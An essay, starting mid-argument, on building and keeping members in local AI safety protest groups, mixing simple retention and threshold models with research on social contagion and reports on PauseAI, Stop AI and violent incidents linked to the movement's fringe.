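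Helen could raise this ceiling to 20 by doubling sign-ups or by halving dropout, but the group would approach it faster if she doubled sign-ups. After *t* months, a group that starts with no members reaches a share of its ceiling equal to 1 − (1 − *d*)^*t*, where *d* is the monthly dropout rate. Getting halfway takes about seven months at 10 percent dropout and more than thirteen at 5 percent.

| Leeds group | Active after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | Ceiling |
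|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 7 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Twice the sign-ups | 14 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| Half the dropout | 9 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

Both groups would have 20 members, but the group with lower dropout would have about 11 who had been active for more than a year, compared with about 6 in the group with more sign-ups. It would therefore have more long-standing members to train newcomers, and half as many newcomers to train.

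Helen could also double the share of sign-ups who become active, perhaps by having coffee with each of them. That would work as fast as doubling sign-ups, so one-to-one meetings could help quickly even if they didn't keep people involved for years.

In real groups, the chance that someone leaves depends on how long they have been coming. Newcomers are usually the most likely to leave, and someone who has come for three years will probably still be there next month. An organizer trying to reduce dropout should therefore concentrate on people's first few months.

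The calculation also assumes that recruitment doesn't depend on the size of the group. If each active member also brought in one new active member every 20 months, the group would gain another 5 percent a month, and at 10 percent dropout the ceiling would rise from 10 to 20. If Helen then halved dropout to 5 percent, these recruits would replace everyone who left, and the group would grow by one a month with no ceiling. This is the strongest mathematical case for relational organizing, since friendships might both reduce dropout and bring in recruits, but it holds only while members still have friends to invite.

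### How long leaders last

If a sole leader has a 4 percent chance of leaving each month, the chance that they are still there after two years is 0.96^24, or about 38 percent. With two leaders who leave independently, the chance that at least one remains is about 61 percent. A third would raise it to about 76 percent.

Replacing leaders quickly helps more. If a group with two leaders always replaces a departing leader after three months, it has about an 82 percent chance of going two years without being leaderless. The group loses both leaders only if the remaining one leaves before the replacement arrives.

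Two leaders who are close friends may not leave independently. They might move to London together, or both resign after the same argument with headquarters. If half of each leader's monthly risk of leaving came from events that made both leave, the 61 percent would fall to about 52 percent. Friendship might also make each leader less likely to quit, which could offset this. A group that loses both leaders can still survive if another member takes over, as many of the small peace groups presumably did.

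### Does protest attendance double every seven months?

*One year of PauseAI UK* (Miller 2026) reports that attendance at the chapter's protests had doubled roughly every seven months, or about 10 percent net growth a month. The chapter could have grown at that rate by keeping everyone and adding 10 percent each month, or by losing 20 percent and adding about 30 percent. At that rate, the 300 people who marched in February 2026 would become a million after 82 months, around the end of 2032.

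The filmmaker Michaël Trazzi questioned the figure in a comment on the post. Trazzi estimated that about 20, 20, 40 and 150 people specifically demanded a pause at four protests over two and a half years. That is an average doubling time of about ten months, but nearly all the growth came at the end. Miller replied that nobody should take seven months seriously as a specific number, and that attendance always depended heavily on how much work went into organizing. One protest in February 2025 was small because Miller was busy.

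About 1,000 people joined the next large march, PauseAI UK's march to Downing Street on 21 November 2026, according to *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, a report in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) gives the same figure. Growth from 300 at the claimed rate would have produced about 710.

How fast attendance appears to have grown depends on which estimate of the February crowd is used. PauseAI's press release (2026) reported more than 300 people, while Pull The Plug estimated 500. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) described marching with "thousands of other people."

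| Estimate of the February crowd | Time to double, given 1,000 in November |
|---|---|
| 150 (Trazzi, pause supporters only) | 3 months |
| 300 (PauseAI) | 5 months |
| 500 (Pull The Plug) | 9 months |
| Thousands (Extinction Rebellion volunteer) | No growth |

PauseAI UK organized the November march, so its share of the February crowd is probably the fairest starting point. Miller thinks 150 is somewhat too low for that share because many people came for both groups. Attendance therefore probably doubled every three to five months, faster than Miller had claimed.

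But the growth may have come mostly in one jump. In *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, Foot (2026) reported in September that tens of thousands of people had signed up within days, after Jacob Coxon's warning and news stories about AI agents hacking companies. Miller told Foot that only two people had come to the first protest in 2023, growth had been fairly steady since, and everything had changed the week before. If at least 20,000 people signed up, the November crowd was at most 5 percent of the number of sign-ups.

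Hundreds of people marched in London on 5 December, according to Mills. Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug organized that march, so the smaller crowd doesn't mean that PauseAI had lost support in two weeks. The November turnout moves the long-range forecast only three months earlier. Starting from 1,000 and doubling every seven months, PauseAI would reach a million in about September 2032.

### Whether slow organizing suits short timelines

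Many people in these groups expect dangerous AI within a few years, so a method that takes until 2032 would come too late to help them. Trazzi made this objection using a forecast that AI would outperform top human experts by February 2029. If the number of marchers doubled every seven months, it would reach about 10,000 by then. Trazzi gave a 50 percent chance that growth would continue, a 10 percent chance that an alarming AI incident would multiply the crowd, and a 10 percent chance that the government would then act, for a combined chance of 0.5 percent.

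Miller thought 0.3 was a better estimate for the incident and argued that the odds aren't independent, because a government would be fairly likely to act after an incident that serious. Both points are reasonable, though all of these numbers are guesses. Miller also prefers to measure time by AI progress instead of years, since AI progress drives people to join.

PauseAI UK's ambition of 10,000 dedicated volunteers raises the same problem. When Miller replied to Trazzi, the chapter had about 20 people who spent more than three hours a month helping behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who fairly reliably came to events when asked. Going from 100 to 10,000 would take nearly four years if the number doubled every seven months. At 5 percent monthly dropout, the chapter would then need 500 new active volunteers a month to stay the same size. Counting anyone who gives five hours a month as a dedicated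 volunteer, Miller gave the chapter about a 20 percent chance of reaching 10,000 before AI transforms society, or 50 percent with ten staff.

PauseAI replies that interest is likely to arrive in a sudden surge, which a campaign can use only if it already has people who know what to do. September 2026 shows why they are needed in advance. If 100 volunteers each held two one-to-one meetings a week, they would need 100 weeks to meet 20,000 newcomers, most of whom would have lost interest long before their turn. A thousand volunteers could do it in ten weeks.

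This is a good argument for training organizers early, but it depends on keeping them. If the next surge comes in two years and 10 percent of volunteers drop out each month, 8 of every 100 trained today will still be active. At 5 percent monthly dropout, 29 would remain, and at 2 percent, 62 would. A campaign that expects a surge within months should probably put more effort into sign-ups and first conversations. One that expects to wait for years has more reason to work on friendships and manageable jobs, if those do keep people involved.

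### Thresholds and critical mass

A very small difference in who is present can also start a surge. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the advantages of joining in begin to outweigh the disadvantages for that person.

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, that brings in the third, and so on until all 100 are rioting. But if the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the first person still breaks a window and nobody joins.

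The two crowds are almost identical, yet a newspaper would probably call the first a mob of radicals and the second law-abiding people watching one troublemaker. For the same reason, a tiny protest outside an AI company is weak evidence that few people in the city care. Helen might need to persuade only one hesitant person to come a little earlier than they would like, perhaps by offering to meet them at the station.

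More generally, if *F*(*x*) is the proportion of people with thresholds of *x* or less, and *r* is the proportion taking part now, then *F*(*r*) will take part in the next round. Participation stops changing when *F*(*r*) equals *r*, which can happen at more than one value of *r*. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* describes how Thomas Schelling found this in a related model, which he applied to activities such as faculty seminars and volleyball games. The same people in Leeds might keep a meeting of fifteen going if they expect fifteen to come, but all stay at home if they expect three.

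People also have thresholds for leaving. Granovetter gives the example of a boring lecture, where nobody wants to be the first to walk out. A local group could similarly fall apart after one or two departures, even if most members had been content the week before.

Thresholds are hard to measure in advance, and Granovetter doesn't try to explain where they come from. The model also assumes that people are more willing to act when others do, which wasn't true of the Hong Kong students in 2016.

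In *The Critical Mass in Collective Action* (1993), Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver argued that collective projects are often started by a small number of people with unusual interest and resources, who contribute while most others wait. These people matter most when early work achieves little by itself but makes later work more valuable. For example, someone has to find a room, write a talk and build a mailing list before an evening of a newcomer's time achieves much. In other cases, the first contributions produce most of the benefit. If ten letters are enough to get a meeting with an MP, the fiftieth adds little, and people have less reason to write it.

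On this view, Helen first needs to find the few people who would do a lot, even if they aren't a typical cross-section of Leeds. In Marwell and Oliver's simulations with Ralph Prahl, networks did better when one central person knew many others, because that person could find the biggest contributors. But a group organized around one such person has a 38 percent chance of still having its leader after two years.

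### Centola's experiment

Granovetter's riot model assumes that everyone can see everyone else, but people in a city mostly see what their friends do, so it matters who knows whom. Information and disease are simple contagions, which one contact can pass on. They spread fastest through ties to distant acquaintances, because close friends tend to know the same people and hear the same news. A complex contagion spreads to a person only after several contacts, so friends who know one another may spread it better.

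Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, compared the two kinds of network directly. He recruited 1,528 people from health websites and gave each of them six or eight anonymous "health buddies." In half of the networks, a person's buddies were often each other's buddies too. In the other half, he rewired the ties at random, keeping the number of buddies per person the same, so that a person's buddies were rarely connected to each other.

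One person in each network then sent messages inviting their buddies to register for a health forum that nobody outside the experiment could find. Whenever somebody registered, their buddies also got a message. After three weeks, an average of 54 percent of people in the clustered networks had registered, compared with 38 percent in the random ones. Registration also spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. A second message made people significantly more likely to register, and a third made them slightly more likely still. Centola could not detect any effect of further messages, partly because few people received that many.

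The results on return visits bear more directly on who stays. Fewer than 15 percent of those who registered after one message came back to the forum, compared with more than 30 percent after two messages and 40 percent after three. Centola assigned the networks at random but not the number of messages each person received before registering, so some of this difference could be a selection effect. Returning once to a website is also very different from attending meetings for a year.

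The buddies never met or spoke, so friendship can't explain the results. If the results carry over to local groups, hearing from several members may help a newcomer even before any of them is a close friend. Centola expects reinforcement to matter more for difficult behaviors, such as the demanding protests da Rui and Fournes have in mind, but tested only an easy one.

### Scattered members and tight clusters

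Suppose six AI safety group members each have five friends who might join. If the members live in six different towns and have no friends in common, they know 30 possible recruits between them. If they all live in Leeds and share friends, they might know only 10, but each of those 10 would know three members.

| | Six towns | Leeds |
|---|---|---|
| Possible recruits | 30 | 10 |
| Members each one knows | 1 | 3 |
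| Recruits if one contact is enough | 30 | 10 |
| Recruits if people need two contacts | 0 | 10 |

The scattered members do better at recruiting people for something easy, such as signing a petition. But they recruit nobody for an activity that people will join only after two friends have, even though they know three times as many people.

Real people don't follow such strict rules. Someone with one friend in the group will occasionally join, and someone with three often won't. In this example, the Leeds members recruit more people only if a person with three friends in the group is more than three times as likely to join as a person with one. If the chances were 5 percent with one friend and 30 percent with three, Leeds would gain 3 people and the six towns 1.5. If they were 10 and 27 percent, the six towns would gain slightly more than Leeds. *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by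 a trade-off* (Wan, Riedl and Lazer, 2025) presents a more general model of when clustered networks spread behavior better, in which adoption and reinforcement are both matters of degree. The trade-off is between reach and reinforcement.

Weak ties are useful for easy actions. *The Critical Periphery in the Growth of Social Protests* (2015), by Pablo Barberá and colleagues, found that the many Twitter users on the edges of the network, who each posted little, together did about as much to spread messages about protests as the committed core. PauseAI's surge in September also came after news coverage, and most of those tens of thousands of people can't have had friends in the campaign. But sharing a post or signing up takes only a minute, so neither case shows that weak ties can keep someone coming to a library every fortnight.

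A tight cluster also runs out of people to invite. Suppose the ten active members in Leeds each list 20 friends. Because they share many friends, the 200 entries include only 100 different people. Ten of those come to a meeting and three stay. The three new members each list 17 new people, about 50 in all, of whom five come and one or two stay. If each round keeps adding half as many members as the one before, the group will gain six people in total and then stop growing.

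Those six might still help the group more than a hundred signatures would. But to keep the group growing, Helen would need a stall, a public talk or a news story to attract strangers, each of whom would bring a new list of friends. Recruiting from effective altruism and AI safety groups, as PauseAI advises founders of national groups to do, has the same limit, because those groups overlap and organizers may soon be approaching the same people.

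### One city, several towns or an online group

AI safety groups often have too few members in any one place. Suppose 24 members live in six Yorkshire towns, including Leeds, with four in each. Half would attend a meeting in their own town, 15 percent would travel to one in another town, and 40 percent would join a video call.

| Arrangement | Average number at a meeting | Chance that at least 3 come |
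|---|---|---|
| One group in Leeds | 5 | 92% |
| Six town groups | 2 | 31% |
| One online group | 10 | Over 99% |

The six town groups would have the highest total attendance, about 12 people across their meetings. But most of their meetings would have two people or fewer, and a newcomer who found one person waiting in a café might not return. The groups would also need six leaders, and if each leader had a 4 percent chance of leaving every month, about two of the original six would remain after two years.

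The Leeds group would have better meetings but would mostly serve people who live in Leeds. The other 20 would come so rarely that they might never get to know anyone. Distance seemed to matter at the Los Angeles meetup too.

The online group would reach the most people with the fewest leaders. Its members could encourage one another, and PauseAI began with weekly calls. But the colleagues and neighbors of a member in Harrogate would still have heard only her talking about AI risk, so they would get little reinforcement. Meeting in person a few times a year might turn some online acquaintances into friends.

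With these numbers, the best arrangement would probably be a group in Leeds, a regular call for everyone else, and two or three gatherings a year that people travel to together. A town could start its own meetings once it had about eight interested people, since at least three would then turn up 86 percent of the time. PauseAI UK waits for enough enthusiastic volunteers before it starts a local group, which makes sense for this reason, provided that it gives people in smaller towns something to join in the meantime.

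## Fieldwork and incidents in which close ties caused problems

A local group can keep nearly all its members and still do its job badly. Members who enjoy one another's company may stop reaching out to other people, avoid subjects that would make meetings unpleasant, or leave every decision to a few old friends. Attendance sheets don't show these problems, so much of the best evidence comes from ethnographers, who spend months or years with a group and write down what people say and do.

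### Friendly groups that limited outreach and political talk

For *Elusive Togetherness* (2005), the sociologist Paul Lichterman followed nine Protestant volunteer and advocacy projects in a midsize American city after the 1996 welfare reform. Many of their members hoped to build lasting relationships with poor families and with the organizations that served them, but only one project clearly succeeded.

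Lichterman attributes the difference to customs about how members should behave together. Volunteers from evangelical churches tried to befriend families leaving welfare, but they saw care as a matter between individuals and said little about the wider conditions those families lived in. In the successful project, an alliance of churches working in one neighborhood, members often stopped to discuss how they were relating to the residents and changed their approach when things were going badly. With only one success in nine, other factors could also explain why the project did well.

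In *Avoiding Politics* (1998), Nina Eliasoph describes the more than two years she spent among volunteers, recreation clubs and activists in American suburbs. People who raised broad political worries in private often dropped them once the group met. At one meeting of a high school parents' group, a father reported racist incidents at the school, and the others soon went back to fund-raising.

Eliasoph thinks these volunteers kept to jobs they could finish and avoided problems that seemed too big because they wanted everyone to feel that ordinary people could make a difference, not because they were indifferent. An AI safety group could easily do the same. If Helen keeps meetings cheerful by sticking to letters and leaflets, a member who doubts that a treaty is possible may never find a good moment to say so.

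Neither study shows that friendship caused the problem, since people can also keep a conversation pleasant with someone they barely know. Close friends may even find it easier to disagree. An organizer who holds potlucks would still be wise to set aside time for arguing about strategy.

### Friends as unelected leaders

Jo Freeman's essay *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, which began as a talk in 1970, is about women's liberation groups that had rejected leaders and formal rules. Freeman argued that any group that lasts develops a structure anyway. Without formal rules, that structure usually comes from friendships. Friends talk between meetings, listen to one another more closely and support one another's ideas. They can end up running the group without conspiring to, and the other members can't vote them out because nobody elected them.

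Suppose Helen, Dan and Ruth are at the pub and settle the date of the next protest. A newcomer who left early to catch the last bus only finds out about the decision later. If this keeps happening, she may stop coming, and Helen will probably assume she lost interest.

Freeman recommended that groups choose people for specific tasks, hold them accountable to everyone else, rotate the jobs and share information widely. She drew on her own experience and didn't measure how often friends take over a group. Cathy Levine replied in *The Tyranny of Tyranny* that small groups of friends sustain people whom large formal organizations wear out. Both could be right, since people inside the circle of friends may thrive while others drift away.

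### Who belongs to AI safety groups

*Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001), a review of research on how friends resemble one another, found that race and ethnicity divide Americans' personal networks most strongly, followed by age, religion and education.

A group can stay uniform even when most of the people its members invite are unlike them. Suppose 8 of the 10 active members in Leeds work in software, compared with 5 percent of the city, and each invites ten friends. If half of a software worker's friends also work in software, and 5 percent of everyone else's do, then 41 of the 100 people invited will be software workers. If one in five of them joins, but only one in twenty of the other 59, the group gains about eight software workers and three others, making the newcomers almost as uniform as the current members. Helen would therefore need to find out why people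 in other jobs say no, as well as asking members to invite a wider range of friends.

Data on real groups are poor. PauseAI and PauseAI US do not appear to have published the age, sex, ethnicity or education of their members. PauseAI recruits among effective altruists, and surveys of effective altruists have found that about two thirds are men and three quarters are white. Transformer's reporter described the crowd at the March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's office as mostly men and nearly all white, but this was only a personal impression of a single event.

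The same article cites a 2025 report by Seismic that found that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men. If that is right, a group made up mostly of men is missing many of the people most likely to share its worries.

A shared outlook can also keep people away. An anonymous commenter on Transformer's article wrote that newcomers who don't accept "the doom thinking" are made to feel crazy. Others agreed, though people with a grievance are more likely to comment than people who felt welcome. Transformer also reports a survey, then about two years old, in which 17 prominent AI safety experts named insularity as one of the field's biggest mistakes.

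### The split between PauseAI and Stop AI

PauseAI doesn't let volunteers break the law, even peacefully. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI and, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), bonded over the idea of civil resistance. They founded Stop AI in 2024. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, said "I kicked them out" in an interview with Goldman (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026).

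In February 2025 police arrested three Stop AI protesters, including Reichstadter, for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. PauseAI US later said it had not worked with Stop AI since that group began. Transformer notes that PauseAI organized a protest with Kirchner in 2024, but both accounts can be true if the protest took place before Stop AI began.

Two people who met through PauseAI left to start Stop AI, a more confrontational group. They would count as two losses in a retention table, although both stayed in the cause and PauseAI wanted them out. UnHerd reports that Reichstadter, one of the two founders, left Stop AI in August 2025 amid internal disputes, while Stop AI says it removed both founders that year.

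### The lockdown of OpenAI's offices

Kirchner had close local ties. He had helped found Stop AI, lived in Oakland and organized with people who considered themselves his friends. Some of them thought he was under great strain from believing that AI would soon kill everyone, including his sister. One older activist sometimes talked to him about calming down.

Stop AI elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, in late October 2025. About three weeks later, according to Hall and another organizer, Kirchner walked out of a planning meeting after an argument over the wording of a message. Hall says that, that evening, Kirchner demanded access to the group's money and punched him several times when he refused. According to Hall, Kirchner apologized the next day but said he no longer believed in nonviolence.

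Stop AI expelled Kirchner, and members called the police. After he missed a court hearing, they found his home unlocked and empty, so they alerted the police again and warned AI companies. In a statement reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, the group said it knew of no specific threat but feared he might be a danger to himself or others. It also told him its members cared about him.

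OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices on 21 November. Goldman reports that callers had told police Kirchner was threatening to go to several of the offices and "murder people." City Journal cautioned that it was unclear whether Kirchner was the man reported making threats near one office. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* quotes a Wired report in which an OpenAI security official told staff there was no indication of an active threat. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026, so the public has heard only other people's accounts.

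Kirchner's friends didn't prevent the crisis, and falling out with them may have made it worse. Hall suspects that he felt betrayed when other members wanted a more hopeful message. But people who knew him well noticed the change within a day and raised the alarm. Stop AI's elected leader could refuse a founder access to its funds, so Kirchner didn't get money that members feared he would spend on a weapon.

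### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside the company's headquarters. Prosecutors allege that he threatened to burn the building down and kill everyone inside, and that he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses.

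Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported in July that he faced local and federal charges, with a preliminary hearing set for 19 August. His lawyer said he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time.

His known ties to AI groups were weak and online. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he joined its public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. PauseAI says he had no role in the group, attended no events and took part in no campaigns, and that its moderators once warned him about an ambiguous message. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that Discord itself banned him after the attack.

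He also joined Stop AI's online forum, where he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says he stopped posting when he was told firmly that it would. Journalists from Longview Investigations saw the question and contacted him. He told one of them privately that he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs," a reference to the man charged with murdering the head of a health insurer. When asked in a remote interview in January 2026 whether someone should kill Altman, he said no, because one person wouldn't make much difference. He said that videos and arguments by well-known AI safety advocates had drawn him into the subject. None of these accounts mentions a friend in a local group.

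### Whether groups make violence more or less likely

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of these groups, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalize young, anxious people even if nobody calls for violence. Elmore replied that PauseAI has always prohibited violence and that the suspect had only taken part in a public server. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against confusing groups that want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology violently.

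PauseAI argues that without organized, peaceful movements, desperate people would act alone with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, thinks nonviolent organizing gives people an alternative to violence. Transformer points out that decades of alarming messages about the climate have not produced the violence one would expect if such messages reliably radicalized people. But that comparison is about messages, so it provides little evidence about the effect of having friends in a local group.

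The two cases can't settle this. A critic could point to Kirchner, who had close ties and allegedly turned violent anyway, and PauseAI could point to Moreno-Gama, who had hardly any. A researcher would need to know how many equally frightened people belong to groups, how many don't, and how many of each become violent. Violence is so rare that even good counts would leave a lot of doubt. People inclined toward violence may also seek out confrontational groups or be expelled from cautious ones, which would skew the comparison.

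### The dispute over a mass movement

Two months before the lockdown, Leicht argued against building a popular movement, partly because of incidents like these. He thinks opponents will blame everyone in AI safety, including researchers who have nothing to do with the movement, for its worst members.

Leicht also expects a large movement to be taken over by simpler and more popular causes. He argues that extinction risk alone won't draw enough people to a march, so organizers will appeal to people angry about jobs, the environment or technology companies, and those people will gradually change what the movement demands. He worries too that politicians will stop believing in genuine public concern once they learn that funders helped organize it. He prefers narrower organizations that speak for a particular group, such as young people or artists.

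Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, takes the opposite view. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes its report, which describes most AI advocacy as expert-driven, slow and cut off from the public. The report's researchers think movements could pressure companies and governments to be as cautious as the public wants. Cathy Rogers, a co-author, told Transformer that technical and policy people underestimate how well the public can understand complex subjects.

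Rogers says the climate movement can include very different groups because they agree on one overall goal. She wonders whether people worried about AI could find one. She also accepts that confrontational groups can help or harm other groups in the movement. In her example, Insulate Britain annoyed the public by blocking roads but drew attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups then won policy changes.

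PauseAI's experience partly supports Leicht's concern. One volunteer leader in Australia estimates that about half of the people who join there care much less about extinction than about other problems with AI. The leaders respond by keeping their message to politicians and journalists focused on extinction. PauseAI US welcomes people with any concern about AI, as long as they agree with its proposed solutions.

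Someone who attended the London march in February 2026 complained that a PauseAI speaker there didn't mention extinction. The same person disputed PauseAI's claim that participants came to support a pause during the closing assembly. By this account, people at each table listed their worries, nobody seemed to change their mind, and the organizers had agreed beforehand to demand a pause.

Leicht and Social Change Lab are mostly arguing about political influence, but local organizers face a similar choice. If Helen welcomes a union member who is worried about layoffs, the group may spend less time on extinction. If she makes concern about extinction a condition of belonging, the group may stay small and uniform. She could instead say plainly what the group is asking for and let people support it for their own reasons, roughly as PauseAI US does.

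### Two organizations called PauseAI

The quarrel over PauseAI's name shows how one organization's personal conflicts can affect another. In their June 2026 funding appeal, da Rui and Fournes noted only briefly that PauseAI US was separate. Dave Kasten, whom Elmore has repeatedly criticized online, replied that this was not candid enough, because the two organizations had been closely linked at the start.

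Kasten accused Elmore of personal attacks on people in AI safety and said both organizations had refused to speak out against the attacks. A PauseAI US employee defended Elmore for telling people that it is wrong to work at AI companies, and said the organization's top priority was getting volunteers to meet congressional offices. Another reader looked through Elmore's posts and found much of what she wrote appealing. PauseAI said Fournes, who knew the history better, would respond after returning from leave.

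Another commenter doubted that any disclaimer would help while both organizations used the name. The shared name affects local volunteers as well as donors. A volunteer at a stall in Leeds may have to answer for Elmore's posts without ever having met her or having any say in what she writes.

### Codes of conduct, vetting and control of the name

PauseAI's main safeguards are a code of conduct for members, moderation of its online spaces, and a license that lets PauseAI Global withdraw its name from a chapter. It was also arranging to control the web domains and social media accounts that chapters use, but hadn't finished by June 2026. Elmore says PauseAI also vets volunteers and keeps tight control of its message.

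There is little evidence on how well any of this works. PauseAI doesn't appear to have published how many people it has warned or expelled, or whether it has ever revoked a license. The numbers would be hard to interpret anyway, because a low count could mean that members behave well or that nobody enforces the rules.

The incidents show some limits of vetting and expulsion. Moreno-Gama had no role in PauseAI, so the group could not vet him for a position or revoke a license. Expelling Stop AI's founders kept illegal protests out of PauseAI, but the founders were still free to organize them elsewhere. Vetting can miss even public statements. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired the podcast host John Sherman as director of public engagement. They parted ways about two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he had said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman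 said he regretted the wording.

Banning violent talk also has a drawback. Stop AI's firm answer to Moreno-Gama kept such talk off its forum, but he then stopped posting, so its moderators could no longer notice whether he was getting worse. After the attack, a PauseAI moderator made a more practical mistake by starting to delete his messages, as was routine for banned users. Other moderators stopped the deletion when they realized that investigators might need the messages.

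Friends may be better placed than moderators to notice a serious threat. In *Bombing Alone* (2014), Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert studied 119 lone-actor terrorists. In 64 percent of cases, the person had told family or friends what they intended to do. The study covers only people who went on to act or were caught planning to, so it can't show how often such talk is serious. But it suggests that a group's members should know whom to tell. Helen could agree with two others in Leeds on when they would call the police and when they would first check on the person, so nobody has to decide alone whether a friend was joking.
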